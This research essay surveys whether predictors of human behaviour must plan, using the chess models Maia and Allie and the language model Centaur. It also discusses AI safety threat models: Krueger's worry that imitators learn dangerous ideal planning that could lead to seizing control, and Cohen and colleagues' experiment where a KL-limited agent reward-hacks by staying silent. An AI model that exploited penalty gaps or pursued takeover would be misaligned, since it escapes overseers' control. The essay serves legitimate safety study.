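Suppose a system predicts how the owner of the cake shop would spend two weeks planning to cut costs. The owner would never make the staff work nights, but the system has inferred only that the owner wants lower costs. If night shifts would have saved money in one of every 200 past decisions, the system's predictions could be right 99.5% of the time. Then energy prices change, night baking becomes the cheapest option, and the system produces a detailed, workable rota for it. A system that planned badly would have made the same mistake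 about the owner's goal, but its rota would probably not have worked.

A reply in the same exchange was that training can correct such errors. If one model uses a bad decision theory, a closely related model with a better one will predict better, and the learner can switch to it once some examples distinguish the two. That seems right, but in the cake shop the examples that distinguish the two goals are rare until prices change, and by then the system is in use. Another comment was that a wrong decision theory is a mild fault, and that a design that can't tolerate it won't tolerate worse ones. This is also fair, but it is an argument for robust designs and doesn't make a misread goal easier to notice.

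Christiano accepted most of the premises. He expects a system that solves the same problems as people to contain consequentialist reasoning somewhere, and he thinks its designers probably won't understand that reasoning if they didn't put it there. He disagreed about what researchers should do as a result. He imagines systems that defer to people, who can correct a bad theory of decisions later, so he sees less need to perfect the theory first.

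### Predicting chess moves without looking ahead

Chess allows a fairly direct test of the third premise. The goal is known, the planning is deep, and websites have recorded billions of human decisions. A strong chess engine has the right goal and plans very well, so it would predict human moves well if the right goal and good planning were enough.

Chess engines built to play well predict fewer than half of the moves people make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested engines on games from the website Lichess, using about 500,000 positions for each of nine bands of player rating. It left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches through possible continuations, chose the human's move 33–41% of the time. Limiting how far ahead it searched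 made it play worse but didn't make its moves more like people's. The version that searched deepest was the best predictor of almost all players, including those much weaker than it. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves.

They then trained a network called Maia to predict human moves, with a separate version for each rating band and 12 million games per version. Maia doesn't search. It takes in the position and the last few moves, and outputs the move to which it assigns the highest probability. At their best, the versions predicted 51–53% of moves correctly, each on players near the rating it had trained on. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did in almost every comparison.

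Adding a small amount of search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Taken alone, this is evidence against the idea that a model has to plan in order to predict people who plan.

### Search that stays close to human play

The result depended on how the search worked. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took the same Maia networks and added search with different settings. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time, favours moves that have led to good positions or that a network considers likely, and finally plays the moves it explored most. This approximately maximises

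Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π), summing over moves a,

where π is the resulting policy, Q(a) is the estimated value of a move, τ is the human policy that Maia learned, and λ sets how strongly the search sticks to human play.

Suppose Maia gives a tempting capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 40%, and search rates the quiet move 0.2 higher on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. The formula makes the two moves equally likely at λ = 0.5 and gives the quiet move 76% at λ = 0.1. With a large λ, the probabilities stay close to Maia's.

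Jacob and colleagues controlled this pull with a search setting called c. The table gives the percentage of human moves they predicted correctly with 50 steps of search per move. For Go, they used a network trained on professional games.

| Players predicted | Network alone | c = 5 (close to human play) | c = 2 | c = 0.5 (far from it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
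| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are about 0.1 points or less, and the gains follow the pattern we would expect from Taylor's argument. Search adds at most 0.2 points for the weakest players and 1.1 for the strongest, who presumably plan more. It also helps more when players have longer to think. For players rated 1900, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in 15-minute games where each move added 15 seconds. The 2.2-point figure is less certain because there were fewer of these longer games.

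The earlier result was therefore about search that strayed too far from human play. Some planning helps predict people who plan, provided it starts from what people tend to do.

The benefit isn't universal. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, Jacob and colleagues found that a similar method predicted people about as well as plain imitation, though it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy when playing against copies of that policy. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders in that game, another case where skill at pursuing the goal didn't make an agent good at predicting people.

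### What average accuracy misses

Judged by playing strength, planning seems to matter more than a gain of a point or so might suggest. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games, treating moves much as a language model treats words. Allie also predicts how long a person would think, when they would resign and who will win. Without search, it predicted 55.7% of moves, against 51.6% for Maia and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not built to play chess.

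Zhang and colleagues then let Allie search longer in positions where it expected a person to think longer. Accuracy rose to only 55.9%, and the improvement appeared among players rated 2300 and above. But against opponents rated about 2500, the version without search performed like a player rated 2136, and the version with adaptive search like one rated 2528. Spreading the same total search evenly across all positions gave a rating of 2318. These figures come from a trial of 7,483 games with 2,412 people on Lichess.

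Most moves in a chess game are fairly easy to guess, and a few decide the result. A predictor can miss those few and still have high average accuracy. Similarly, a model predicting what researchers do could get most routine steps right but miss the ideas that made the project work.

Later models made larger gains by other means. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) built a small network that takes the board, the last 20 moves and the clock as input. Without search, it predicts 55.2% of moves in somewhat slower games. Adding the move history to a board-only version raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4. *Maia-2* (2024) had already replaced the separate Maia networks with one that adjusts to both players' ratings, and it predicted most kinds of move better, from good moves to mistakes.

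In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model that couldn't see the clock played too well when people were badly short of time. Its moves cost it about 15 hundredths of a pawn less than theirs did, on average. A model that could see the clock came within 1.4 hundredths. Feeding that second model a comfortable clock in 183,426 real positions from time trouble lowered its rate of serious mistakes from the human level to 9.0%. It had apparently learned how people's play deteriorates when they have less time to plan, although nobody had given it a planner to interrupt. (Other researchers have tried to infer each player's planning budget from their moves.)

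Some models still use search, though. *Matilda* (2026) describes the network Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves and starts from it in a search that models how strong players and particular individuals depart from typical play. In current practice, then, a network without search does most of the predicting, while search captures some of what distinguishes experts.

### Planning that nobody built in

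A network that runs no search program may still plan internally. If it does, Maia's success without search isn't evidence against the claim that predicting planners requires planning. In the forum discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant objects that predictors are just models fitted to past observations, with no agent inside trying to make its forecasts come true. The reply is that the best-fitting model may well be a consequentialist, because planning, unlike a collection of rules of thumb, works across many situations.

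Whether trained networks plan is partly an empirical question. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Maia-3, notes that networks trained on a strong engine's judgements can reach grandmaster strength at chess without any search. These networks can play as if they were planning, but they could still be relying on extremely good pattern recognition.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internal activity of Leela's network with its search program switched off. They replaced the activity on individual squares with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this on certain squares that mattered only for a later move damaged the network's choice of the current move unusually badly. A simple probe of the internal activity could also identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They had selected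 positions with a single clear best line, so this is good evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions, but weaker evidence that it does so in quiet ones.

Leela's network had learned from the results of a search program, which might have taught it to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no search program during training or play. The researchers could read from the agent's internal activity where it planned to push the boxes, and changing that activity changed what it did. This supports the prediction that planning can emerge without anyone supplying it.

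Neither network was trained to imitate people, so Maia may or may not do anything similar. The AI researcher David Krueger has asked whether an imitator that does learn to plan would plan as humans do or in a way closer to ideal planning.

### Predicting choices outside games

In experiments on gambling, participants choose between two sets of possible payments with stated probabilities. Here, built-in theory has competed directly with general-purpose learning. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review the results. A classical theory says that people choose a gamble with probability proportional to

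exp( Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ), summing over its possible payments,

where pᵢ is the probability of payment xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is how much the person values it. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with u as the reward. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, replaces pᵢ with a distorted version, because people don't treat probabilities at face value.

Psychological models predicted people's choices between gambles better than off-the-shelf machine learning when there were only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic learning methods beat the psychological theories. With over 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a model that combined several classical theories matched the network with far less data. In these studies, building in a theory of goals and errors reduced the data needed but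 was not necessary for predicting well. Needing less data could matter a great deal for predicting how people carry out two-week research projects, because few people keep complete records of them. Zhang and colleagues report a milder shortage even in chess, where most online games are fast and data on slow, careful play is scarce.

Ho and Griffiths also warn that models trained in one domain may fail in a related one. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many domains at once. They further trained Llama, an open language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well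 after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story. Nobody built a planner into Centaur, although Llama's original training data included a vast amount of text by people pursuing goals.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task description with an instruction always to answer with the letter J. A person would have answered J, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the records rather than on the instructions. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have objected that Centaur can recall far longer strings of digits than people can. Both failures occurred in situations unlike the training data, and they would have been hard to predict from Centaur's high accuracy on new participants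 in the same experiments.

### Present, built in or understood

Planning does have to be *present* in the predictor for some predictions, but not for all. Counting is enough to predict the walker's ordinary evenings, and a network can predict half the moves in a fast chess game without running a search. Search helps more as the player's skill and thinking time increase, and that trend very likely continues beyond 15-minute games. A system that predicts two weeks of original research very probably has to do something that deserves to be called planning, though this extrapolates far beyond the chess experiments.

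Designers mostly do not need to build planning into models that predict people. Neural networks have learned to look ahead on their own, and models without a planner predict people's choices between gambles, and their behaviour in many laboratory tasks, better than theories that contain one. Building in some search or psychology still helps when data is scarce or the people being predicted are experts.

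Designers can get accurate predictions without understanding the planning, since nobody can explain in much detail how Maia or Centaur makes them. For safety, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Maia never has to infer what a chess player wants, which is the part of the problem that worried Taylor. If a parent deliberately loses to a child, a predictor that assumes the parent wants to win will wrongly predict good moves, but such games are too rare to affect its score. Centaur's trouble with the letter J is closer to the case Taylor described, although it involves a simple choice rather than an elaborate plan.

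Safety may also not require full understanding. Ho and Griffiths describe a method that uses an opaque predictor to find gaps in a simpler, readable model, which is revised until it predicts about as well. Researchers applied the method to over 10 million judgements about which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare, and recovered the features the opaque model had been using. For the cake shop, such a readable model might reveal that the system had never taken night shifts into account, if the owner's past decisions included enough cases where night shifts made a difference.

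## Whether simplicity favours a human planner or an ideal one

People plan only a few steps ahead, settle for a decent option and lose interest. An ideal planner has none of these limits, so a description of one can leave them out. If an imitator's training favours short descriptions, the imitator might model people as a planner that is better than they are, and possibly much more dangerous.

### Krueger's argument

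David Krueger set out this worry in 2019 in a short forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. The argument has three steps.

1. A flexible model with a reasonable preference for simplicity, trained to imitate human decisions, should end up with a good approximation of the process behind those decisions. That process involves planning.
2. The approximation won't be exact.
3. The imitator might therefore contain a planner that differs from the human one. It could be dangerous, because resources and influence are useful for almost any goal.

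Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. The imitator might learn the same kind of planning without the limit. Krueger explained in the comments that errors would tend in this direction because superhuman planning is presumably simpler than human planning under most reasonable priors. "Get cake" is shorter than "get cake the way this person would", and a simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of description.

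Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. Small mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and designers might be able to restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan.

### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in a stronger form. In this version, an imitator finds that the simplest description of some human actions is "accomplish X optimally". In a similar context, it does whatever is optimal for X, which typically includes taking control of humanity to make sure of X. Cohen and Hutter reject both the claim about the simplest description and the claim about what the imitator would do.

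Cohen and Hutter argue that human actions are easy to tell from optimal ones. A planner that is optimal in the frightening sense would take over the world to make its success more certain, and no human has ever done that in any context. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is clearly not planning in this way. They think the opposing argument draws its appeal from two different ideas of competence: doing sensible, high-quality work, which resembles what people do, and seizing every available resource, which doesn't.

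They also point out that one model has to fit the whole dataset. Suppose that in a few contexts every recorded action happens to be optimal. The imitator still needs a description of human planning for everything else, so switching to ideal planning in those few contexts would take a longer description than using the human planner throughout. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this problem, but it's unclear how anyone would collect one, because people can't generally recognise optimal actions.

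Perhaps a messy learner could still settle on a wrong explanation that is only a small edit away from the right one. Cohen and Hutter answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced learner would make the edit. Krueger's own example depends on this point, because removing a limit on planning is a small edit. The answer works if the data include cases where the limit changed what the person did.

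### The walker, with many evenings and with few

We can apply both arguments to the cake-shop walker, using invented numbers. Suppose describing human planning takes 40 more bits than describing ideal planning. The human hypothesis predicts a purchase on 70% of evenings. Under the ideal hypothesis, the walker pursues cake perfectly except for a slip on one evening in a thousand.

The ideal planner starts ahead by 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. Each evening the walker passes the shop without buying anything favours the human planner by 0.3/0.001, or 300 to 1, and each purchase favours the ideal planner by about 1.4 to 1. Ten typical evenings, with seven purchases, favour the human planner by about 2.2 million to one, or 21 bits. After twenty evenings the human planner is slightly ahead, and after thirty it leads by about ten million to one.

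Suppose the record covers a single week in which the walker bought cake every evening. Krueger's argument works on this record. The evidence favours the ideal planner by 12 to 1, on top of its existing advantage of a trillion to 1. If the shop starts delivering, the imitator may order cake at all hours.

It fails again if that week is part of a much larger record of the walker's life. Nothing but human planning explains the rest of the record, so every serious hypothesis already includes those 40 bits. The rival is now "human planning everywhere, except ideal planning at the cake shop". If the exception takes 15 bits to describe, the week of purchases makes up for only 3.6 of them, and plain human planning leads by about 2,700 to 1. (The week's record was also very coarse. A perfect pursuer of cake would have bought more than one slice, and a note of quantities would have shown the difference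 on the first evening.)

Krueger's argument therefore holds only if ideal planning is simpler than human planning and the data also contain little that separates the two. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires broad data and a learner that reaches the best explanation of all of it. An imitator trained on a vast amount of human behaviour probably has the broad data, but it is less certain that it reaches the best explanation.

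A commenter on Krueger's post put the objection in Bayesian terms, arguing that the evidence would immediately rule out any hypothesis of dangerously powerful planning because the people in the data don't take over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument but was thinking of a neural network, not an exact Bayesian. A network might learn in sudden insights, discovering planning first and the human limits and shortcuts later, and it would be dangerous in between. Designers can avoid part of this danger by giving a half-trained system no control over anything. But training has to stop at some point, and the network could still lack the human limits that matter only in rare situations.

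### Whether imitation or optimisation comes first

A related forum dispute concerns how an imitator comes to plan. On one view, the system plans because it is imitating someone who plans. On the other, it contains a planner with its own aim and imitates people because that serves the aim.

One participant thought existing language models strongly resembled the first picture. It is much easier to get them to plan by having them imitate a person who plans than by finding a case where they must solve a hard problem to predict a person. The participant took each stronger model of this sort as weak evidence that any switch to the second picture would come later than its proponents thought.

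Another participant argued that simplicity would eventually favour a switch. A human brain takes a very long time to describe in full, so a hypothesis that describes one directly starts with a low prior. But brains are not random, and a good enough reasoner could infer many of their features from evolutionary history and the rest of the world. A hypothesis containing such a reasoner might be shorter than one that describes the brain directly. The participant also thought that reasoning this good can't be separated from having goals, so they expected an agent inside the imitator. They couldn't name a concrete milestone for the switch.

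The replies focused on what training penalises. Working out human behaviour from first principles takes little description but a lot of computation, and a network can do only a limited amount. The counter-argument was that, among algorithms that fit inside a network, training penalises complexity much more than slowness. Someone else expected systems to do both to some degree and doubted that anyone could settle the matter in advance. The step from good reasoning to goals looks like the weakest part of the case for a switch, because it relies on a particular theory of rational agents rather than on observations of trained networks.

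Cohen and Hutter give another reason to think a planner inside an imitator might do little harm. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. To predict a person, the imitator would give the routine that person's goal and available actions. If the resulting plan involves sending emails, the routine has only worked out which emails the person would send, and no emails have been sent.

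### An optimiser held close to an imitator

In current language models, some of the optimisation comes from a separate stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward it receives. The reward is never exactly what they want, so they also penalise the policy for straying from the original predictor, usually using the KL divergence, KL(policy‖predictor). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine how much protection this penalty provides in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

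If the predictor were the human, anything the human never does would carry an infinite penalty, as slow stacking did for the block-stacking robot. But suppose the human never does X and the predictor gives X a probability of 1 in 22,000. The predictor is still excellent, because KL(human‖predictor) is only about 0.00005 nats. A policy that always does X has an infinite KL divergence from the human but a divergence of only ln 22,000, or about 10 nats, from the predictor, so a designer who gives the policy a budget of 10 nats allows it to do X.

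A good predictor might well leave X that much probability, for a reason related to the exception at the cake shop. If event E has never happened, the hypothesis "human planning until E happens, then whatever earns the most reward" has made the same predictions as plain human planning, so no data count against it. Its probability relative to plain human planning stays at its prior value of 2^−Δ, where Δ is the number of extra bits in its description. With Δ = 15, that is about 1 in 33,000, and a policy can follow the hypothesis completely for a penalty of 10.4 nats.

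The theorem of Cohen and colleagues generalises this calculation. Informally, whenever an event E happens for the first time, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward from then on while satisfying

KL(policy‖imitator) ≤ K(E) + K(U) + K(n) + d, measured in bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward being maximised, and d is a small constant. The number n is an input to the search for the policy and depends on how close to the maximum the reward has to be and how well the imitator has predicted events so far. Adjusting the target reward can often keep n simple. The divergence covers the policy's whole future rather than a single step.

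This bound doesn't depend on the human's behaviour, so it holds even if the human would never do anything of the kind. More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that later unprecedented events have longer descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since the cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

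The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real system can do. It also shows only that such a policy exists, and a real training run might not find it. Still, it fits with Cohen and Hutter's defence of plain imitation. An imitator acting alone would follow the 15-bit exception about once in 33,000 cases, while a reward-seeking optimiser can put nearly all its probability on that exception.

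Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make things worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if designers limit this distance, which adds up differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are the reward-maximising ones, even if the designers have a perfect copy of the human.

### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice using Mixtral, an open language model that is now outdated. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. A separate model rewarded the agent from 0 to 1 based on how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (pieces of words). The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats over the conversation.

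With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these rewards into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of it. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success.

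When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral's above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence.

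They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behaviour differed more from that of real people than from that of the model of them. But their estimate is a guess, and Mixtral's training text might have included things like blank dialogue templates, which would make silence less strange.

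The experiment gives fairly good evidence that an optimiser can exploit a simple pattern that the predictor has not ruled out. But the pattern in this case was silence, which is hardly ideal planning. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not confirmed the part of their argument that says reward-maximising behaviour is simple *because* it maximises reward. The central premise of Krueger's argument is very similar, and the experiment does not test it either.

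### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose holding the optimiser close to a more cautious imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had earlier described this imitator, which keeps a set of leading models of the human. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier models. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human to choose with the remaining probability.

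Suppose one leading model gives the walker a 70% chance of buying cake and another gives 60%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it buys with probability 60%, walks on with probability 30% and asks in the other 10% of cases. Then the shop closes down, and one model predicts that the walker will go home while the other predicts a break-in. The lower probability is now zero for both actions, so the imitator always asks.

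An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models, so a strange hypothesis adds a little probability to strange actions. If the imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of its models assigns, a strange hypothesis can only reduce an action's probability. As long as the true model of the human is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the human, and the principle becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

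The chance that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most α divided by that model's prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so requests become rarer. Cohen presented the same imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a limit on what a planner hidden inside it could accomplish, so the imitator is also a partial answer to Krueger.

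Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the idea in a simulated travel agency. The human recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the human. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is around 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

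The guarantees assume that one of the models is the true model of the human, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda regard as unrealistic in many settings. Designers also have to choose α without knowing the true model's prior weight. When Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed using a version for large language models, no practical one existed. They suggested that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to rely on it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because it might miss an important possibility.

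### Asking a mentor less often

Later work still has the agent ask for help but relies less on imitation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's and that its rate of asking falls towards zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The agent needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and what it learns in one must carry over to similar ones. Progress can be slow if situations vary along many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the upper bound on the shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/22), where T is the number of steps, so a million steps only cut the bound by about half.

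*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into the reward instead. Policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained on the pessimistic reward did better without one.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent itself wary of novelty. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and potentially a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or lower. For example, if L is 100 and the plan would lead to either a constant reward of 1 or a constant reward of −100, a 2% chance of the bad outcome is enough for the agent to hand over control. The agent also hands over at random to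 learn from its mentors, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent's own optimising never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. If "breaking into a shop" has a short enough description, for example, the agent won't be the first to do it. The guarantee doesn't cover a harm that takes a long description, even if every mentor would have avoided it.

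## Why simplicity does not separate human goals from human mistakes

In the cake shop example, twenty evenings were enough to favour a human planner over an ideal one, because the two hypotheses predicted different behaviour. Other explanations of the walker predict the same behaviour every evening and differ only in the goals they assign to the walker. More observation can't separate these explanations, but a preference for simplicity might. A machine could learn the walker's goals and errors together and keep the simplest combination that fits the behaviour.

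Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method fails. They prove part of their case, but the claim that matters most in practice is a conjecture.

### A planner and a reward for every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann define a *planner* p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). The planner represents the person's skill and foresight as well as their false beliefs, biases and lapses. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

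The observer in this setting knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, and so can predict what the person would do in any situation. Any ambiguity that remains therefore can't come from a lack of data. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy picks one action in each state. Allowing only one action per state loses little generality, because a state can include the person's whole history.

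A small version of the cake shop has two states, *alone* and *with a friend*, and two actions, *buy* and *walk on*. The walker always buys cake when alone and never when with a friend. If a friend comes along on three evenings in ten, the walker buys cake on the usual seven. Each evening is independent of the others, and the score for buying includes any later regret.

Suppose the walker wants to give up cake, so buying scores −1 and walking on scores 0. The walker takes the action with the higher score when a friend is there, but gives in and takes the one with the lower score when alone. This pair, the *dieter*, is compatible with the policy, and many people would find it believable.

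But every other reward function also has a compatible planner. For any policy π and any reward R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π. Compatibility therefore puts no restriction on the reward, and requires only that the planner produce π for at least one reward.

That proof uses a strange planner, and one might hope that most planners favour sensible rewards. Counting them doesn't help. The small cake shop has four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of the four to each reward function. If every assignment is equally likely, then the walker's policy has a probability of 1/4 under every reward, and observing it changes nothing. More generally,

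P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over planners p,

and nobody can calculate this likelihood without a prior over planners, P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's principle that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". Here the "is" is the behaviour and the "ought" is the reward.

Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an even simpler example. An agent presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again, and so on. The agent might want to press the first button, with the switch causing a malfunction, or it might want to press whichever button the switch selects. We can't tell which is right, even though we know the agent's complete algorithm.

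### Half of the worst possible regret

A machine that doesn't know the reward might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the reward is. Regret measures how well it succeeds. The regret of a policy π under a reward R is the value that π loses compared with the best policy for R:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R).

A theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits what any such policy can achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to planners. For every policy π,

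max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R.

So whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R be a reward function for which the best policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the gap between them is as large as possible. If the machine's policy earns V, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the best policy earns −m and the machine's policy earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that total. Because R was chosen to maximise the gap, M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have.

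In the small cake shop, the worst case is a reward of 1 for buying and −1 for walking on, or the reverse. A machine that always orders cake has a regret of 0 per evening under the first reward and 2 under the second. A machine that tosses a coin to decide has an expected regret of 1 under both, half the maximum. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example, in which an agent that alternates between two states loses half the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

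Everitt and colleagues proved the theorem for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. A referee of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann objected that the draft's version of the theorem was hardly new, since an unknown planner distorts behaviour much as unknown corruption distorts an observed reward. The objection seems right, and the published paper credits Everitt and colleagues with the bound.

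The bound is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns the worst case across all reward functions, including ones that no human has ever had. Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. The usual way to avoid such results is to give some hypotheses more weight than others from the start, usually because they are simpler.

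### Measuring simplicity

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates it with a watch that shows one o'clock. It could be three o'clock if the watch is running two hours slow, or ten o'clock if a friend has set it forward as a joke. Most people still believe it is one o'clock, because an accurate watch is a simpler explanation.

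Inferring the walker's reward from behaviour is like inferring the true time from a watch that may be wrong. The planner corresponds to the watch's errors. The simplest assumption about a watch is that it has no errors, and the same assumption about a person implies that they want everything they do. We can check a watch against another clock, but we have no second instrument for measuring the walker's reward.

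Applying the razor to planner-reward pairs requires a numerical measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x.

A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most strings have no such pattern. Bédard (2025) shows in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, by counting the available short programs, that more than three quarters of all strings of a given length can't be compressed by more than two bits.

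The simplicity prior gives each object x a weight of 2^−K(x). These weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. Each weight is also, up to a constant factor, the probability that a computer outputs x when coin tosses generate its program.

### Three pairs that restate the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy π but that nobody would accept as a description of what a person wants. They call these pairs *degenerate*.

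The *indifferent pair* combines a planner that always returns π with a reward function that assigns zero to everything. Under this explanation, the walker wants nothing and follows π regardless of reward.

The *greedy pair* has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for the action that π selects and 0 for any other. Under this pair, the walker wants to take every action they take, so none of their actions counts as a mistake.

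The *anti-greedy pair* reverses both the planner and the reward function. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is −R_π. Under this explanation, the walker would prefer any other action to the one they take, but always chooses wrongly.

The rewards in the small cake shop are as follows.

| Reward function | Alone, buy | Alone, walk on | With a friend, buy | With a friend, walk on |
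|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R_π | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −R_π | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The greedy and anti-greedy planners are both compatible with the walker's behaviour. When the walker is alone, the greedy planner compares 1 for buying with 0 for walking on, and buys. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 with 0 and chooses the lower value, so it also buys. When a friend is there, both planners walk on.

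One can reverse any pair in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the negative planner treats every reward as if its sign were the opposite. It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

and (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is.

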